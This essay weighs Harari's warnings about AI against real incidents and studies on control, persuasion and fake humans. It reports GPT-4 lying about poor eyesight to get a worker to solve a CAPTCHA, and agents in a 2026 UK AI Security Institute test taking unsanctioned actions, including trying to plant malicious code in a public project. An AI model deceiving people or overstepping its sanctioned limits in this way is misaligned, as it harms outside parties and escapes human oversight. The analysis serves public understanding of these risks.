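Facebook's algorithm could only rank what people had posted. AI agents in 2026 can write and run code, use websites and work through long tasks with little supervision, so they are a better test of Harari's claim. Harari gives an early example in *Nexus*. In 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the goal of getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model claimed to have poor eyesight and got a hired worker to solve the puzzle. But GPT-4 had no web browser, and a researcher had to carry out its commands.

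In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing how well new models could carry out cyber attacks, with no such helper involved. On the morning of 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project, and stopped the tests. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute knew of no real-world harm.

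The attempt to get malicious code into the software project was the most serious case. The institute called the attacks "unprompted" and said they targeted "real people and organisations". The institute had turned off the usual safeguards and left the internet connection on, so the public would not normally encounter a model in this state.

Anthropic has examined four earlier incidents from cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Because Claude had been misinformed, these incidents are weaker evidence that it decided to attack real systems.

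Anthropic also searched a large group of transcripts for similar cases. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This suggests such cases were rare, although Anthropic was relying on Claude to assess Claude's own behavior.

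The British cases fit Harari's definition far better than Myanmar does. People set the tasks, but nobody told an agent to attack a public software project. The incidents show that a system can do things its operators never asked for, to people who have never heard of it. They don't show that AI has purposes of its own, because the models chose only how to carry out the tasks people gave them.

### Whether people stay in control

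In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, against Harari, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. They expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity did, at a pace that depends on how quickly institutions adopt it. They argue that a capable system gains power only when somebody gives it access to something like a bank account or the power grid. People can limit that access, monitor what the system does and build in ways to stop it.

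The July incident supports them up to a point, since monitoring raised the alarm and staff shut the tests down. Anthropic's four incidents support them less. The tests should have kept Claude off the internet, but a configuration error gave it access, and limits on access work only if people set them up correctly.

Harari's best reply is that people can keep formal control after losing real control. If an algorithm draws up all the options and a ruler only picks one, the algorithm has done most of the governing. In a democracy, he warns, electing a human president may become "an empty ceremony" if voters cannot understand or challenge decisions made in a "black box" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2024). At Davos he imagined AIs creating a financial system too complex for any human to understand. Courts and elections can correct errors only if somebody can recognise the errors. This is still a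 prediction, but it addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument, which the Myanmar case does not, because Facebook's executives could have changed the goal whenever they liked.

Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, thinks Harari understates the danger of extinction. Harari wrote in August 2024 that computers were not yet powerful enough to destroy civilisation by themselves, and that the danger came from "our own shortcomings". One of his examples was a paranoid dictator who gives a fallible AI the power to launch nuclear weapons. People who share Shapira's worry think that an AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone without a dictator's help, even if humanity were united, by pursuing a goal that leaves out something humans need.

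Harari acknowledges this possibility on the first page of *Nexus*, where he says that AI may "enslave or annihilate us". He also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which more than a third put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. But he calls an uprising of killer robots unlikely and concentrates on an AI arms race between states and on a world in which algorithms that nobody understands run people's lives. Shapira has the stronger argument on one point. If AI chooses its own means and nobody has solved the alignment problem, human unity would help people regulate AI but would not by itself make a very powerful system safe.

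Mustafa Suleyman, now chief executive of Microsoft AI, accepts much of the warning and still wants to build the technology. The notes to his September 2026 episode of *Leading*, on Alastair Campbell's website, begin with the question "Can Artificial Intelligence stay subordinate?" In another interview, summarised by Stellar Moments, he said that people should create a superintelligence, an AI smarter than all humans combined, only if they are sure they can control it and that it will stay subordinate to them. He has also warned that AI without the right safeguards could overwhelm humanity, according to the notes for the BBC's *Mustafa Suleyman, Artificial Intelligence pioneer* (2026).

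A story Harari told at Davos could serve as an answer. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves. The story is partly legend, and the mercenaries arrived with their own ambitions, whereas an AI gets its goals from its training. But training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. Suleyman's rule would need a test that could make people sure of a system before they relied on it, and in July 2026 the agents acted against real targets during testing.

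## What AI could do to democratic debate, and the remedies Harari proposes

Harari thinks AI can damage a democracy just by joining its debates. "Democracy in essence is a conversation, whereas dictatorship is a dictate," he said in *The next 50 years*, a recorded public interview. Before a country decides on war or taxes, its citizens have to argue about them. In the twentieth century, newspaper and broadcast editors chose most of the topics. Harari pointed out that Lenin and Mussolini edited newspapers before they ruled countries. Algorithms now do much of the editors' job on X, TikTok and Instagram.

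Chatbots can also join the debate themselves, and one system can hold millions of conversations at once. A person who confides in it every evening may come to trust it as a friend. Harari draws attention to this *simulated intimacy* because the affection may be one-sided, and whoever controls the system can use the trust to sell a product or a politician. AI systems can also pose as people in conversation. Because of these *fake humans*, people who argue with strangers online cannot know whether they are talking to a person. Harari expects them to stop trusting strangers, which would end the conversation.

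He gave a short version of this argument at a United Nations summit in Geneva in early July 2023, a few weeks before the *Leading* episodes. He said that if people can't tell real humans from fake ones, "trust will collapse, and with it, at least free society" (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust*). He thought dictatorships might "manage somehow". That is plausible, since a dictatorship doesn't need its citizens to trust one another, and dictators often prefer them not to.

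Dictators have a different reason to worry about AI. Harari told Ian Bremmer in GZERO Media's *AI is a “social weapon of mass destruction” to humanity* that AI, unlike every earlier technology, can "take power away from us", and a dictator has the most power to lose. In *Nexus* he recalls the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard. An AI that manages a dictator's information would need to mislead only one person, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past many separate institutions. Terror would not help the dictator either, because "you can't send an AI to the gulag", as Bajaj puts it.

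### Whether AI can win arguments

The best evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from experiments in Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The models moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, compared with a control group. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

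In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

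AI won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, but it seemed more human to the participants. The long, fast replies that make AI so persuasive therefore also reveal that a bot isn't human. A disguised bot would still argue about as well as a coached champion, though, and its operator could run thousands of them.

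Harari says fiction has an advantage over truth because truth takes more work to find. These experiments complicate that claim, since AI makes facts easy to produce as well. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But they also found a trade-off between quantity and accuracy. When they told a newer version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the 2026 experiments, participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims. This is a problem for democratic debate, which relies on somebody noticing errors.

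None of this amounts to damage to a democracy. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of them had taken part. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will give a campaign's chatbot that much attention. Rival parties can use the same technology, which may cancel out some of its influence, but the companies that build the models would then gain power by deciding what the models will argue for.

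Changing people's minds is also a normal part of democracy. The harm Harari predicts is that people will stop trusting and talking to one another, and neither set of experiments measured that. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average.

### Intimacy and disguise

The experiments offer little support for the idea that AI persuades people by understanding their individual thoughts and desires. In The Guardian's October 2025 conversation, Harari said that companies can now "decipher and also manipulate human desires and thoughts". Yet when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models personal information about the people they were talking to, persuasion rose by less than half a point. Telling the models to use moral reframing, or a canvassing method that draws on people's own experiences, worked less well than simply telling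 them to be persuasive.

However, these were short conversations between strangers, and Harari is worried about relationships that last for months. One of his examples in *Nexus* is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot "girlfriend", which encouraged him. Chail was seriously mentally ill, so his case is weak evidence about ordinary voters. But he had created the chatbot himself on a companion app, so the case does show that a chatbot can build intimacy without posing as a human.

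The evidence that AI can pass as human is stronger. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had participants chat by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants picked it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it only 36 per cent of the time.

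These participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to spot it, which people reading replies under a news story usually aren't doing. Harari is right that people can't rely on their own judgement to identify AI in a short text conversation, but it is less clear that trust will collapse as a result. People might instead trust only those they have met, or verified accounts, which would narrow public debate but not end it.

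### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

Governments and their agents were using AI for covert propaganda in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, describes a Russian campaign, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". Both used ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the accounts.

The Russian operators ran a fake institute called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, did much of the centre's published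 research themselves.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, with more after the war between the US and Iran began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). About a dozen outlets carried the articles. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

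Mass commenting, the part of these campaigns closest to what Harari fears, did worst. The more successful parts relied on old methods such as forgery, front organisations and false bylines, with people in charge and AI helping them write. Still, OpenAI can catch only people who use its own products. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o by training a second model to pick the most persuasive replies. A propagandist could run something similar on a laptop, where no company would see it.

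### A ban on fake humans

Harari's best-known remedy is to make fake humans illegal. He would allow AI in classrooms and clinics as long as it identifies itself. He has compared fake humans to counterfeit money, which governments punish severely because it would destroy trust in real money. Vanham and Gordon reported that in Geneva he proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who create such bots and let them operate unchecked.

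Part of this is now law in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act does not provide for prison sentences. California has had a narrower law since 2019, which forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote.

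Opponents object that a ban would restrict free speech. Harari replies that free speech is a right for humans, not bots. This overlooks the person who usually chose to run the bot and can claim the right to speak through it. Maria Ressa's experience gives him a better argument. She faced organised online attacks in the Philippines from 2016, and at a London event with Harari in October 2026 she said she had learned how "free speech could be used to pound you into silence", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). An operator with thousands of bots can drown out real people, so a rule against disguised bots may protect more speech than it restricts.

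Enforcement is harder. Prison terms would not deter people running bots from Moscow or Tehran, and a platform that can't recognise bots from their writing may have to ask its users to prove they are human. Collecting passports would put dissidents, whistleblowers and others with good reason to stay anonymous at risk. A separate body could instead confirm that an account belongs to a person without telling the platform who it is, but users would have to trust that body, and a person could still paste in AI-written replies.

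Labels would also solve only part of the problem. They would let citizens know whether they are talking to a person, which Harari's argument about trust requires, but they wouldn't protect citizens from a machine that is persuasive or that builds intimacy with them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Liability for what algorithms promote

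Harari also wants companies to answer for what their algorithms promote. If a user posted a lie, he would hold the platform responsible for choosing to show it to millions of others, as Facebook's algorithms did in Myanmar, but not for the post itself. Courts would need access to the platform's records to establish what it had promoted and to whom. The obvious risk is that companies would avoid lawsuits by burying anything controversial, including accurate reporting.

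In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. But in 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok after its algorithm showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a choking "challenge" and the girl died attempting it. The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. Companies can then argue that the US Constitution protects their recommendations as speech. A few weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had said that a platform's choices about its feed can count as protected expression, though Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this would hold if the platform left those choices to an AI.

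Harari's language could therefore help either side. If the algorithm "decides", its choices look less like the company's protected speech, but the company can also say that it never made them. The EU avoids this problem by regulating the system as a whole. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their recommendation algorithms, pose to elections and public debate. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

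### Safety spending and new institutions

Harari's other proposal in Geneva was a minimum level of investment in safety. In *The next 50 years*, he estimates that developers spend about $100 making AI more powerful for every $1 they spend making it safe. A legal minimum would need a definition of safety spending that accountants could check, and companies would have an incentive to interpret it broadly. For instance, they could count the work of teaching a model to follow instructions, which makes it safer but also easier to sell. The EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on the most advanced models require developers to explain how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents, but neither sets a minimum safety budget.

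No list of rules can cover dangers that nobody has thought of, so Harari puts more faith in institutions that can notice new problems and respond. They would need expert staff, access to the companies' models and the power to act on what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute has the experts, but the government set it up without the power to block a model. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, fine them and restrict their products. Regulators with this much power need courts and journalists to watch them, as Harari's argument about self-correction implies.

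In the Guardian conversation, Harari said he had been "in the business of anxiety" and now wanted to rebuild trust in human institutions. Rory Stewart answered that this would mean rebuilding the institutions themselves. He said government was much worse than he had imagined before he entered it, and that his former boss, Liz Truss, had treated politics as a matter of Instagram and campaigning.

Stewart and Harari agree that liberal democracy is in trouble and that AI will make matters worse. But Harari thinks democracy rests on information technology, while Stewart treats technology as one pressure among several. Stewart expects the next 20 years to bring stagnant incomes, higher defence spending and more conflict, with poorer public services as a result. He has the stronger argument, because it would be a mistake to persuade people to trust institutions that keep failing them. Ressa pressed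 Harari on the importance of facts, which she said "anchor our shared reality", even if stories hold people together. She wanted journalists to say plainly when a leader is lying.

### Where the trust goes

Harari predicted in Geneva that trust would collapse. In August 2026 he instead told The Economist that trust is already moving from people to algorithms, and that it is the most important resource in the world, ahead of oil, money or chips, according to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Harari* (2026). ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian state outlet's translation of part of the interview, includes two of his examples: people who despise journalists still get their news from an algorithmic feed, and people who distrust bankers put their money into cryptocurrencies.

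The feed is a good example of this trend, though many people use one more from habit than trust. Cryptocurrency is a poor example because Bitcoin follows fixed rules that people wrote, so by Harari's own coffee machine test it is automation, not AI. If he is right about the trend, his ban on fake humans will do less than he hoped, because people who prefer to trust a machine won't mind a label saying that it is a machine.

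He also told The Economist that AI could take control within ten years, but that humans were still in charge in 2026. He said the people leading the AI revolution call its outcome inevitable because this frees them from responsibility. At the London event that October, he told Ressa that he didn't want to stop AI development, since existing systems can do a lot of good in medicine and transport. "But don't race to superintelligence," he said. The spending rule is the only measure he proposed in Geneva that would directly slow such a race, because it would take money that companies would otherwise spend on making AI more powerful.
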